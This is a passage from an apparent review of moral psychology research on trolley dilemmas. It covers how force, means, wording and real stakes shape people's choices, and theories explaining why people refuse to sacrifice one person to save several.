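A pair of cases on the Moral Sense Test avoids this problem, because the agent throws a switch to divert the train in both. When the train had to hit the one person for the five to survive, 56% thought the act permissible, compared with 72% when his death was only a side effect. This difference of 16 percentage points (*w* = 0.17) is far smaller than the gap between the Switch and Footbridge cases, so using someone as a means seems to explain only part of that gap.

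McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024), in *To beckon or not to beckon*, tested force and means together in more varied stories. Their 2,213 participants, from Ireland, Britain and the United States, each read four stories and said whether they should act. The researchers' statistical model gives these approximate percentages for acting:

| | Death is a side effect | Death is the means |
|---|---|---|
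| No physical force | 79% | 55% |
| Physical force | 67% | 47% |

The effect size, equivalent here to Cohen's *w*, was 0.10 for force and 0.23 for means. An earlier meta-analysis by Feltz and May also found only a small effect of means.

The two large studies differ on whether force matters more when the death is also the means of saving the five. Bago and colleagues found that it did in Western countries. McHugh and colleagues found that it mattered slightly less, though they advise caution about that result. The studies used different stories, and the effect may depend on details that neither team varied.

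Responses to one of the stories, devised by the philosopher Peter Railton, show that people don't always reject violence. A suicide bomber is running towards a crowded bus as the doors close. A passenger who is getting off can push a large man into the bomber, so that the bomb kills those two on the pavement instead of five people on the bus. Even when the man's death was the means of saving the five, 56% of participants said the passenger should push him. When his death was a side effect, 72% did. The passenger uses as much force as the bystander on the footbridge, so force alone can't explain why so many people refuse to push the heavy man.

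### The number saved and the size of the harm

If people only added up welfare, the number of people saved should make a large difference to their judgements. There is less evidence about the effect of numbers than about that of force. *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* includes a version of the Switch case with one person on each track, so turning the trolley only changes who dies. This version drew the least agreement of the five scenarios in that research. People therefore seem to want some gain from redirecting the trolley.

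Beyond that point, a larger number may not matter much. *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* found that it made no difference to the answers. Neither source gives a usable effect size, and it is unclear how many lives would change the mind of someone who refuses to push the man.

The severity of the harm also seems to matter little when it is the same for everyone. In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, the trolley either killed the people it hit or caused them severe but not life-changing injuries. English and Chinese participants were no more willing to injure one person to spare five than to kill one to save five. This fits a general rule against harming people better than a particular aversion to killing, although a strict utilitarian would also answer both versions the same way, since the sacrifice reduces the number of people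 harmed from five to one in each.

### The wording of the question

Several studies have found that people are more willing to say they would sacrifice one person to save others than to say that doing so is right. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, the probability of choosing to act was 51%, and that of judging the act acceptable was 43%. Gold and colleagues (2015) found a larger gap, with 85% of participants saying they would act and 65% considering it permissible, averaged over the Switch and Footbridge cases. Kurzban and colleagues (2012) found that 52.5% would act, even though 66% said it would be wrong.

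So some people expect that they would sacrifice one person to save more, even though they believe they shouldn't. A survey will count them as accepting the sacrifice if the only question is what they would do, and as rejecting it if the only question is what is permissible.

The gap reverses when people are asked about others' opinions. The English and Chinese participants in the 2025 study estimated how many people out of 100 would find the act morally acceptable, then rated how likely they were to do it themselves. Their estimates of others' approval were higher than their own willingness to act. The difference between the two questions accounted for about 5% of the variation in the English ratings and 12% in the Chinese ratings. The study suggests that people like to think of themselves as more principled than others, but it didn't test this directly.

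People's answers can even depend on whether they read the story behind a dilemma. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* (2024) tested this with three dilemmas and 334 French psychology students. Some students read the usual story first, while others read only the questions, such as whether they would push a stranger off a bridge to save five workmen. The story made students more willing to act, partly because it made the plan seem more plausible, but it did not change how appropriate they thought the act was.

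### Spelling out both outcomes

Most versions of the cases describe what will happen if the agent acts, but leave readers to infer that the one person will survive if the agent does not. Petko Kusev and colleagues (2016) stated both outcomes. They also replaced the usual yes-or-no question with a choice between sacrificing one workman to save five and sacrificing five workmen to save one.

According to a summary by the Psychonomic Society, the odds of choosing to save the five were nearly 20 times higher with full information than with partial information. For example, if 40% of people would save the five with partial information, odds 20 times higher would raise that to about 93%. Using a switch instead of a push multiplied the odds by about five, so in this experiment the amount of information had a larger effect than physical contact.

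Missing information probably doesn't explain all of this. The new wording describes leaving the trolley alone as sacrificing five people. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die would not accept that description, and might choose differently if the second option were described as letting the five die. The experiment shows that people's answers depend heavily on how the choice is presented, but not that people who refuse have misunderstood what is at stake.

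### The order of the cases

An earlier case can also change the answer to a later one. Di Nucci asked 152 people about the Switch case, either at the start or after another dilemma. Of the 45 who saw it first, 67% said they should turn the trolley. Of the 32 who had just seen a version with a third track and another potential victim, 56% did, but these groups are too small for the 11-point difference to mean much. The effect was much clearer among the 75 people whose first dilemma had offered them the chance to sacrifice themselves, of whom 39% said they should turn it.

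Order effects pose a difficulty for Thomson's use of verdicts as premises. But they don't explain the gap on the Moral Sense Test, because Hauser and colleagues compared only first answers.

### Why the gap matters

In most of these surveys, a large majority accepted raising the total at one person's expense in the Switch case, but far fewer did so in the Footbridge case. This suggests that people don't object to doing this in general.

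The percentages from the Moral Sense Test come from different people, so they don't show how any one person would answer both questions. On the Moral Machine, everyone answered both. An average of 81% accepted the sacrifice in the Switch case and 51% in the Footbridge case, so at least 30% must have accepted it in the first and refused it in the second. Since those people accepted sacrificing one to save more in the Switch case, they must object to something about pushing the man in the Footbridge case.

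Others refuse in both cases, including perhaps half of the Chinese participants in the 2012 survey. Their answers don't show whether they object to the trade itself or only to killing or intervening.

We can infer little from any of these answers about what people would give up themselves. Bago and colleagues also gave their participants the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Ratings of the sacrifice correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with willingness to harm some people for the greater good, but only at 0.05 to 0.20 with impartial concern for everyone's welfare.

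## Do people choose the same way when the harm is real?

Researchers can't put lives at risk to study real choices, so they have used smaller harms, such as electric shocks, lost meals and lost money. Their experiments test whether the share of people who harm one person to spare several changes when the harm is real, and whether a person's answer to an imaginary case predicts what that person does in a real one.

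### Mice, meals and tuberculosis

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought students into a laboratory one at a time and showed them two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send the current to the single mouse. No mice were shocked, but the students learned this only afterwards.

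Of the 192 students who made this choice, 16% did not press the button and let the shock go to the five. Another 83 students from the same pool only read about the set-up, and 34% of them, about twice the share, said they would not press it. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019), in *What Is the Right Question for Moral Psychology to Answer?*, note that people in virtual reality experiments are also more willing to cause harm than they say they would be.

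How real the choice was depends on what the students believed. Afterwards they rated how sure they had been that the mice were safe, from 0% to 100%, and the average was 55%. Only 12 had been completely certain, and leaving them out did not change the results. Most students also said they had felt very uncomfortable. Still, their doubt that the mice would be harmed must have made the button easier to press.

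Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, objected to the deception, partly because students who have heard of earlier fake-shock experiments may not believe a new one. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, answered that real shocks would not have solved this problem, because students who doubt the experimenter must choose before they know whether the shock will come.

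Colman and colleagues had found the opposite in their own work, without deceiving anyone. Their participants could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose one instead. Among British participants, 91% of those who imagined the choice said they would do this, but only 80% of those who faced it did. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 73% and 49%.

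Bénabou and colleagues used stakes much closer to those in Thomson's cases. They worked with a charity that treats tuberculosis in India, where 380 euros pays for treating five patients, one of whom would on average have died without it. They set aside this sum for patients in one Indian state. If a participant redirected it to another state, the researchers tripled it, which paid for 15 patients and saved three lives on average instead of one. Participants chose by moving a slider on a screen, where a skull was travelling towards three figures and could be diverted towards one.

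In the real version, each choice had a 10% chance of taking effect. The experimenters carried out 23 participants' choices, and the donations paid for 265 patients. In this version, 24% of participants left the money where it was, compared with 21% when all the choices were imaginary. About 25% of the same people refused in the ordinary Switch case.

| Experiment | Acted when the stakes were real | Said they would act |
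|---|---|---|
| Shocks to mice | 84% | 66% |
| Children's meals, British participants | 80% | 91% |
| Children's meals, Chinese participants | 49% | 73% |
| Tuberculosis treatment | 76% | 79% |

The tuberculosis experiment had a good chance of detecting a change of 10 percentage points, so it would probably have detected one as large as the mouse experiment's. The three experiments give no general rule for correcting people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas. Real stakes made people more willing to sacrifice the one when the victims were mice, less willing when they were children who could lose a meal, and about as willing when they were patients.

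The kind of harm may explain part of this. Bostyn and Roets point out that the orphans would not have had the extra meals without the experiment, so every possible choice left them with more food than before. The children were also on another continent and would not feel the effect for weeks, whereas the mice were in the room. The same reply applies to the tuberculosis experiment, because redirecting the money withholds a treatment rather than injuring anyone. That is closer to Foot's case of the scarce drug, which she thought a doctor should give to five patients rather than one, than to pushing a man off a footbridge.

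Colman and colleagues suggest that people who are calm fail to foresee how strong feelings will affect their choices. This could explain why the students who only read about the mice predicted badly, but it doesn't explain the direction of their error, since strong feelings might equally have stopped someone from shocking an innocent animal.

Real stakes seem to matter more reliably when people must give up something of their own. Bénabou and colleagues worried that a 10% chance of a choice taking effect was too small to influence anyone, so they tested a choice between money for the participant and a donation to the same charity. Real stakes with a similar probability drastically changed how generous people were. Colman and colleagues cite a finding that people say they would give up more money to spare others from mild shocks than they actually do. Hypothetical answers about personal sacrifice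 therefore call for particular caution.

### Predicting what a person will do

To find out whether hypothetical answers predict behaviour, researchers have to compare each person's answers with what that same person does. Group averages can't show this, because an average can stay the same while individuals change their minds, and it can shift even if each person's answers still help predict their behaviour.

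The students in the mouse experiment had rated ten trolley-style dilemmas one to two weeks before coming to the laboratory. Those who had rated sacrificing one person as more appropriate were not detectably more likely to press the button. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if there were no connection, was 1.35, and chance could easily produce that result. Among the students who only imagined the mice, it was 2.14, which chance would rarely produce. Measures of empathy, psychopathy and enjoyment of thinking also did not predict the real choice. But students who had approved of the sacrifices pressed the button sooner, doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable about it.

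Evans and Brandt objected to this argument because a clear connection in one group and an unclear one in another do not establish that the connections differ, and a direct test found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets accepted this but said their sample was far too small for that test. The groups also differed in timing, since the students who imagined the mice moved on to that question after the ten dilemmas, while the others had a week or more to change their minds.

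In *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data. They measured each student's preference as the difference between the student's ratings of sacrificing one person and of refusing. The odds ratio rose to 1.56, which was borderline statistically significant. Their Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, favoured neither, whereas the original analysis had favoured "no connection" by 5.6 to 1.

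Bostyn and Roets replied that subtracting loses information, since a student who approves strongly of both options gets the same score as one who disapproves of both. That is a fair complaint, but the data can settle little of this dispute. Only about 30 of the 192 students refused to press the button, and it is hard to find out what distinguishes such a small group.

Later experiments suggest a connection. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2025, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues replaced the mice with people and the fake shocks with real ones. The 794 participants first answered a set of imaginary dilemmas. Bostyn writes in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* that when they came to the laboratory two weeks later, they found three people with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would receive a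 painful but safe shock unless the participant walked up to the third, looked that person in the eye and pressed a button on their shoulder.

The journal article concludes that participants' answers to imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted these choices, while Bostyn's essay for general readers calls the connection very modest. Either way, someone who knew a participant's answers could predict their choice only slightly better than by guessing.

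The researchers also varied how close participants sat to the people they might harm, and whether those people were men or women. Neither made a significant difference. The result for distance is surprising because *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that people are less willing to sacrifice someone who feels physically closer to them. But the two results may not conflict, since feeling close to someone is different from sitting close to them.

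In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recruited 301 people who had answered imaginary trolley cases four to five years earlier and gave them a game in which the trolley destroys money. Each participant had a bonus of one dollar. Bags of money on the main and side tracks represented other participants' bonuses, and pulling a lever sent the trolley to the side track. There were 15 scenarios, with zero, one, three or five bags on each track. One scenario, picked at random, counted for real, and the person making the decision kept their own dollar whatever they chose.

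Participants who had consistently minimised deaths years earlier were 13 percentage points more likely to choose the smaller loss of money in every scenario where the losses differed. But in some of these scenarios one track was empty, and someone who lets the trolley destroy five people's bonuses instead of sending it down the empty track isn't refusing to sacrifice anyone. They may be careless or spiteful. When Dickinson counted only scenarios with unequal numbers of bags and at least one bag on each track, the difference fell to 7 points, too small to distinguish confidently from chance.

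Participants in the game also mostly agreed with each other, with around 87% choosing the smaller loss in all six of those scenarios. Losing a dollar they have just received is a minor harm, and people may be much more willing to add up such harms than deaths or pain.

### Whether prediction is the right test

Several critics of the mouse experiment thought that trolley cases were never meant to predict behaviour. Colman and colleagues observed that most research using these cases measures what people judge morally acceptable, not what they would do. They argued that, to show that judgement and behaviour differ, the experimenters should have asked students in both the real and the imaginary versions whether redirecting the shock was appropriate.

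Their own team had run a similar test with the Ugandan meals. In one version, participants clicked a switch. In another, modelled on the Footbridge case, they had to drag a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat. Significantly more people judged the switch permissible, but the researchers found no significant difference in how many people used each method. Dragging a photograph is a weak substitute for pushing a man, so this is only a hint that the difference between the two cases affects people's judgements more than their actions.

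Plunkett and Greene argue that trolley cases are valuable because the contrast between Switch and Footbridge reveals competing processes inside the same person, and would do so even if everybody gave identical answers. They compare faulting the cases for not predicting real behaviour to faulting an optical illusion for not predicting how good a person's eyesight is. Białek and colleagues add that few people ever have to make such a decision, but everyone judges those who do. Imaginary cases can show what rules people think their community should have and whom they would trust.

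Bostyn and Roets agreed that trolley cases are useful even if they don't predict behaviour. But they disputed the claim that such choices are rare, since someone who tells a white lie also does something dubious for a good result. They also argued that psychologists have based general theories of moral decisions on answers to imaginary dilemmas. For example, people who enjoy thinking give more utilitarian answers, and some psychologists have inferred that careful reasoning produces utilitarian decisions. The mouse experiment found a link between enjoying thinking and choosing the utilitarian option in the imaginary dilemmas, but not in the real choice.

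This reply is convincing against anyone who infers what people would do from their answers to hypothetical cases. It doesn't affect Thomson's argument, because the share of students who redirect a shock can't show whether redirecting it is right.

### Lying, bribing and saying something repugnant

If a trolley choice reflected a person's general attitude to doing wrong for a good cause, it should predict what they do when the wrong is something other than killing. Bénabou and colleagues tested this with five further games. Four were based on a choice between sending 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer and sending 2 euros to another participant. When nothing else was at stake, 93% chose the charity. The researchers excluded the very fastest respondents and everyone who preferred the 2 euros, which left 548 people in the analysis.

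In the lying game, another player picks option A or option B without knowing what either does. Option A sends the 15 euros to the charity, while option B pays that player 2 euros. The participant can send the player a message saying that A pays the player more, which is a lie, or that B does, which is true. More than 90% of players follow the message, so the charity almost always loses the donation if the participant tells the truth.

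In the bribe game, another player will help the charity only for a price. If the participant sends 15 euros to the charity, the other player takes 2 euros and gives nothing. If the participant instead pays the other player the 2 euros, that player triggers a donation of 20 euros. The other player gets 2 euros either way, so refusing to pay the bribe costs the charity 5 euros.

In the statement game, participants could trigger the donation only by declaring, "I support the destruction of the environment." If they declared support for protecting it instead, another participant got 2 euros and the charity got nothing. Almost all the participants cared about the environment. Nobody would learn who had made which statement, and the researchers promised not to use the answers for anything else.

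The two remaining games tested whether participants would follow a principle even when doing so achieved nothing. In one, earlier players had already eliminated a group's donation, and the participant could either make a symbolic choice in the group's favour or give 2 euros to a stranger. In the other, participants guided a figure past red traffic lights. The rule was to wait, but nobody enforced it, and waiting at every light cost them about 2 euros.

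| Game | What the better result required | Refused | Correlation with the tuberculosis choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe | Paying a player who demands money | 20% | 0.05 |
| Group donation | Giving up a symbolic choice | 32% | 0.05 |
| Traffic lights | Breaking a pointless rule | 37% | 0.03 |
| Lying | Deceiving another player | 39% | 0.16 |
| Statement | Declaring something repugnant | 44% | 0.06 |

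Only the correlation with lying was distinguishable from zero, and it was small. Few people were consistent across all six choices, including the tuberculosis one. About 10% always chose the better result, roughly half refused two or three times, and almost nobody refused five or more times.

Confusion doesn't seem to be the reason. Another 122 people played versions in which the honest or decent act also produced the better result, and between 88% and 96% chose it in each game. A single yes-or-no choice measures character only roughly, which may have lowered the correlations somewhat. But they were still much lower than those among the generosity games, where giving to charity correlated at 0.2 to 0.65 with the rest.

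A better explanation may be that "deontological" covers several unrelated objections. The lie cheats someone out of 2 euros, the statement harms nobody, and the bribe rewards a person for behaving badly. Someone can care strongly about honesty and still think an anonymous statement doesn't matter.

### The second shock

Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues added a second decision, which trolley cases lack. After making their first choice, participants watched the shocks and then faced the same decision again, with the same three people in the chairs. About a third changed their choice, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. One participant explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before."

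Bostyn's essay adds that a participant's first decision did not help predict the second. This is compatible with two thirds of participants repeating their decision. If 80% of people redirect the shock in each round, for instance, and their two choices are unrelated, 68% will make the same choice twice.

To see why the switching matters, suppose that every shock is equally bad and count them over both rounds.

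| What the participant does | Shocks to each of the pair | Shocks to the third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirects both times | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Redirects once | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Never redirects | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Someone who wants the least total harm should redirect both times, while someone who thinks it wrong to direct harm at a person should never redirect. Neither has a reason to redirect only once, but that is the only way for everyone to get exactly one shock.

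The order of the two choices also matters. A participant who redirects the shock in the first round and leaves it alone in the second accepts one more shock in total so that the third person doesn't suffer twice. A rule against harming can't explain this, because the participant has already broken it. A participant who leaves the shock alone first and then redirects it chooses fewer shocks only in the second round.

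Some of these choices could still fit a utilitarian view. Once the third person has had a shock, sparing them a second means giving a first shock to each of the other two. This lowers total harm if a second shock is more than twice as bad as a first, perhaps because the person dreads it. But participants who switched mostly talked about sharing the burden rather than the pain getting worse.

Other participants gave reasons that fit neither theory neatly. Some thought that suffering in company was easier than suffering alone, and felt sorry for the person who would be shocked alone. On utilitarian grounds, this could justify shocking two people instead of one, but only if company made each shock less than half as bad. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave the outcome to fate, which had already determined who sat where.

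Most participants did not switch, and being asked the same question twice may have encouraged some to vary their answers. But a sizeable minority seem to have cared about how much each person had already suffered. This concern about fairness depends on neither the total harm nor the act of harming. Researchers can't detect it with a single trolley case, because nobody on either track has suffered yet.

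## What explains the refusal to harm one person for the benefit of several?

Fairness is only one of several possible explanations for the refusal. A person who leaves the heavy man on the footbridge may feel horror at the thought of pushing him, may be following a rule, may dislike intervening, or may want other people's trust. Psychologists have built theories around each of these explanations. The theories can be compatible, since a feeling can lead someone to follow a rule, and both can earn that person a good reputation. But each theory has trouble explaining some of the evidence.

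### Fast alarm and slow calculation

The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed the best-known explanation, the *dual-process theory*. Greene thinks people's answers come from two kinds of mental process: a fast, automatic emotional reaction against shoving someone to his death, and slower, effortful reasoning in which they compare one death with five. In the Footbridge case the emotional reaction is strong and few people override it. In the Switch case it is weak or absent, so the comparison usually decides the answer.

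The early evidence came from brain scans. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, in *Moral Dilemmas*, describe one of the cases Greene's team used, in which villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers when a baby starts to cry. The mother must either smother her baby or let the soldiers find and kill them all. In an easy case, a mother considers killing her baby only because she doesn't want it. Difficult cases like the first produced more activity than easy ones in brain areas linked to conflict and self-control.

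Studies of patients fit the theory too. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, cite research on people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in emotion. These patients show little guilt, shame or empathy, and they accept sacrificing one person to save several more often than other people do. Perhaps they can compare one death with five but don't have the emotional reaction against causing the one.

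If approving a sacrifice takes effort, distracting people should make them approve less often. In a 2008 experiment, Greene's team had 82 people judge dilemmas while watching for certain digits. The extra task slowed their approvals but not their refusals. This suggests that approving takes more effort, but it doesn't show that distraction makes people approve less often.

Later experiments mostly failed to change people's answers. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. In some studies, researchers distracted, tired or hurried people, and in others they encouraged careful thought. Answers were on average 0.06 of a standard deviation more utilitarian when people thought more carefully, a difference that was not statistically significant. Suspiciously few small studies that contradicted the theory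 had been published, and a standard correction for this moved the estimate to −0.02.

Greene had expected the effect to be clearest in dilemmas that involve direct bodily harm, but it was only 0.03 in those. It was a statistically significant 0.11 in studies where researchers had confirmed that their method worked, for instance by checking that hurried people answered faster. So there may be a small effect, but one of the larger experiments, *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, found no sign of it. People who had to answer quickly gave the utilitarian answer 48.6% of the time, compared with 45.3% for people who had to wait.

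*On the Wrong Track* points out that Greene makes two separate claims, that automatic processes produce refusals and that controlled processes produce utilitarian answers. The experiments with distraction and time pressure mainly cast doubt on the second claim. Seeing that five is more than one is easy, and people may do it as quickly as they feel alarm.

A choice can also be hard without a clash between emotion and reasoning. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane give the example of a hospital director who has one liver to allocate and two dying boys who need it. The director has the same kind of reason to save each boy, and presumably the same feelings about both, but the choice is still agonising.

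### A learned dislike of the act

In 2013 the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett separately offered a different account of the two processes, based on research into how animals and people learn. In one process, people value an action by habit, according to how similar actions turned out before. In the other, they predict what the action will lead to this time and judge it by that outcome.

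A simple formula shows how habit works. After each experience, the stored value of an action moves part of the way towards the latest result:

new value = old value + *r* × (result − old value),

where *r* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. Suppose a child who shoves other children gets tears and a scolding each time, which we can score as −10, and *r* is 0.5. The stored value of shoving falls from 0 to −5, then to −7.5, then to −8.75.

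Years later, the same person stands on the footbridge and can predict that a push will leave one person dead instead of five. But the stored value of pushing people reflects earlier shoves, none of which saved anyone. That value is still strongly negative, so they recoil from pushing. Unlike Greene's theory, this one does not set feeling against reason, since a person must care about a predicted outcome to act on it.

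A 2012 experiment by Cushman and colleagues supports the idea that people dislike the harmful act itself. Participants carried out pretend attacks, such as firing a fake gun in the experimenter's face. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of stress, more than when they watched someone else do the same things or made equally energetic harmless movements. Concern for a victim can't easily explain this, because participants knew that nobody would get hurt.

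However, many people refuse even when the act is one that few can have learned from experience to dislike, such as flipping a switch. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) used a version of the Footbridge case in which a switch opens a trapdoor under the heavy man. Of 101 participants, 61% still opposed flipping it, compared with just over 70% in their studies with a push.

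A defender could say that people have learned to dislike making someone's death a step in their plan, however they bring it about. This would explain the trapdoor case, but such a dislike would be hard to tell apart from a moral rule against using people.

### The vaccination experiment

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) gives the example of John, a tennis player who knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In the other, he is about to recommend the dressing when his opponent orders it himself, and John says nothing. Ten of 33 people thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and nobody thought his silence was worse.

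In the best-known experiment, which Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron reported in 1990, participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Participants stated the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their child. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants gave answers well below 9. These reluctant participants accepted about 5 on average, and some would accept no risk at all.

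Suppose a disease kills 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children, and the vaccine kills 6 in 10,000 of those who receive it. A parent who will accept at most 5 vaccine deaths in 10,000 refuses it, which raises the child's risk of death from 6 in 10,000 to 10. If the parents of a million children all did this, about 1,000 children would die instead of 600. If the vaccine killed only 1 in 10,000 and these parents refused it because they would accept no vaccine risk, about 1,000 children would die instead of 100.

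Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, could explain some of this. Suppose a parent treats not vaccinating as the starting point, so that deaths from the vaccine are losses and prevented flu deaths are gains. If losses count double, a vaccine that kills *v* children in 10,000 but prevents 10 flu deaths seems worthwhile only if 2*v* is less than 10. That puts the limit at 5, which matches the parents' average. But loss aversion can't explain the parents who accept no risk, unless they give the prevented deaths no weight.

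The vaccine would reduce the risk to these parents' own child, so they are not refusing to sacrifice one person for others. Yet who dies seems to matter to people. When Ritov and Baron told participants that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway, the bias shrank sharply. *Reluctance to Vaccinate* also reports that people became more reluctant when told that the danger fell on a particular risk group, although the overall risk was the same and no test could show who belonged to the group.

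Omission bias may also affect real decisions. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed readers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. According to Baron and Ritov, mothers who showed the bias tended to be more resistant to the vaccine. This correlation doesn't show that the bias caused their resistance. In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, Connolly and Reb (2003) challenged the whole interpretation, questioning both the "omission" and the "bias" in their subtitle.

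Omission bias can't account for the gap between the Switch and Footbridge cases, because saving the five requires action in both. It better explains the minority who would not even turn the trolley.

### Rules people cannot state

The legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser argue that people make many moral judgements by unconsciously analysing what an agent causes and intends, then applying rules they may never have put into words. They compare this to the way a fluent speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to name the rule it breaks.

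A rule based on the doctrine of double effect, for example, would permit turning the trolley, because the death is a side effect, but forbid pushing the man, because harming him is the means of saving the five. Emotion could still play a part, but the analysis would come first and determine which acts feel wrong.

To see whether people could state such a rule, Hauser and colleagues studied 597 visitors to their website who had approved of turning the train but not of shoving the man, and had explained both answers. They set aside 267 explanations that were blank or added facts to the story, such as that a man's body couldn't stop a train. They counted each remaining explanation as sufficient if it cited any real difference between the cases, however trivial, but 70% were insufficient. Some people attributed their answers to a gut feeling. Others appealed to the numbers in one case and to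 the wrongness of killing in the other, without explaining the switch. Among people who had read some moral philosophy, 41% gave a sufficient explanation, compared with 27% of the rest.

People who can't explain a judgement aren't necessarily following a hidden rule, since Greene's alarm or a learned dislike of pushing would leave them equally unable to explain it. To test the double-effect rule more directly, Hauser and colleagues returned to their two cases that differed only in whether the death was a means or a side effect. They contacted people who had judged one of these cases as the rule predicts, and asked them about the other an average of 20 weeks later. About a third of the 207 who replied also judged the second case as the rule predicts, but some may have done so only because they had changed their minds about such cases. Three of the 23 usable explanations were sufficient.

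Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer provide somewhat better evidence for a tacit rule. Only 10% of their participants consistently defended the view that harming someone as a side effect can be acceptable when harming them as a means is not, but the distinction also affected the answers of people who did not defend it. The comparison was imperfect because in the stories the victim "will die" when the harm is a means but will only very probably die when it is a side effect.

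### The rewards of being trusted

The theories so far concern what happens in a person's mind, but Everett and colleagues asked why people might have developed such intuitions. They suggest that our ancestors preferred to cooperate with people who seemed unlikely to harm or use them, so people who visibly recoiled from sacrificing others would have attracted more partners and done better. Over many generations, this could have made refusal the natural response, even in people who are not thinking about their reputation.

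One test of whether this refusal earns trust used a two-player game. The first player receives some money and can send any part of it to the second. The experimenter multiplies whatever the first player sends, and the second player decides how much to return. Sending a lot pays off only if the second player is trustworthy.

In the version with real money, 144 participants first learned what their partner had said about the Footbridge case. They sent 59% of their money to a partner who opposed pushing the man, and 40% to one who approved. In a separate study, participants thought better of a partner who approved of the push if that partner had found the decision very difficult.

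Bostyn and Roets repeated the research in 2017. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the replication as successful. Everett and colleagues had already found an exception. When an injured soldier asks his comrades to kill him before the enemy can capture and torture him, people trust comrades who would do it more than those who would refuse.

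People's trust in others may depend more on whether they share a moral judgement than on whether the others refuse to do harm. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, told 930 people about a doctor in a military hospital who could divert leaking gas from a room of patients to a room with one soldier in it. Each participant had 10 credits to share with a partner. Participants who would divert the gas sent about 2.7 more credits to a partner who agreed with them than to one who disagreed. Among those who would not divert it, the difference was about 1.5 credits, again in favour of a partner who agreed. Most participants favoured diverting the gas, so utilitarian partners received more overall.

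Agreement between partners doesn't explain all the results on trust. In the original studies, participants who would push the man showed no consistent preference between partners who supported the push and those who opposed it, and in one study they expected a partner who opposed it to return more money. If people simply trusted those who agreed with them, trust would reward whichever view was already common and could not explain why refusal became common in the first place.

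Another difficulty is that refusing may not predict how trustworthy someone is. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* found that people expected those who would not open the trapdoor to be more trustworthy than those who would, but they were not. If that was also true in the past, choosing them as partners would have brought no benefit, and it is unclear why the preference would have lasted.

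*The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* found that people see those who refuse to sacrifice one person for several as warm and those who accept the sacrifice as competent. Everett (2018) found in *The costs of being consequentialist* that, for a range of social roles, people still preferred those who reject instrumental harm. The role mattered only for impartial beneficence, or treating everyone's welfare as equally important. People preferred a friend or spouse who did not do this, but had no such preference for a political leader.

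### What a single answer hides

In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, a moral rule forbids the action that would produce the better result, such as killing one person to save five. People who refuse may be respecting the rule or may just dislike intervening, and people who agree may care about the five or may be indifferent to killing. Collecting more answers to dilemmas with this structure can't separate these motives.

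*Process dissociation*, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced in 2013, adds dilemmas in which acting breaks a rule and also makes things worse. A person who cares about outcomes should refuse to act in these dilemmas but not in the ordinary ones. The *CNI model*, which Gawronski and colleagues published in 2017, also adds dilemmas in which a moral norm requires someone to act, for example to stop another person from causing harm.

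The CNI model is named after the three tendencies it measures. Consequences determine a person's response with probability *C*. If they don't, the norm determines it with probability *N*. If neither does, the person does nothing with probability *I* and acts with probability 1 − *I*.

Three hypothetical groups differ in their values of *C*, *N* and *I*. The rule-followers have *C* = 0.2, *N* = 0.5 and *I* = 0.5. The passive group has *C* = 0.2, *N* = 0 and *I* = 0.75. The careless group has *C* = 0, *N* = 0.2 and *I* = 0.5. In an ordinary dilemma, the rule-followers act because of the consequences in 20% of cases. They follow the norm and refuse in half of the remaining 80%. In the other 40%, they act half the time, so they act in 20% + 20% = 40% of all cases. The table gives the percentage of each group that would act in each kind of dilemma.

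| Kind of dilemma | Rule-followers | Passive | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, acting does more good than harm | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Norm forbids acting, acting does more harm than good | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Norm requires acting, acting does more good than harm | 80% | 40% | 60% |
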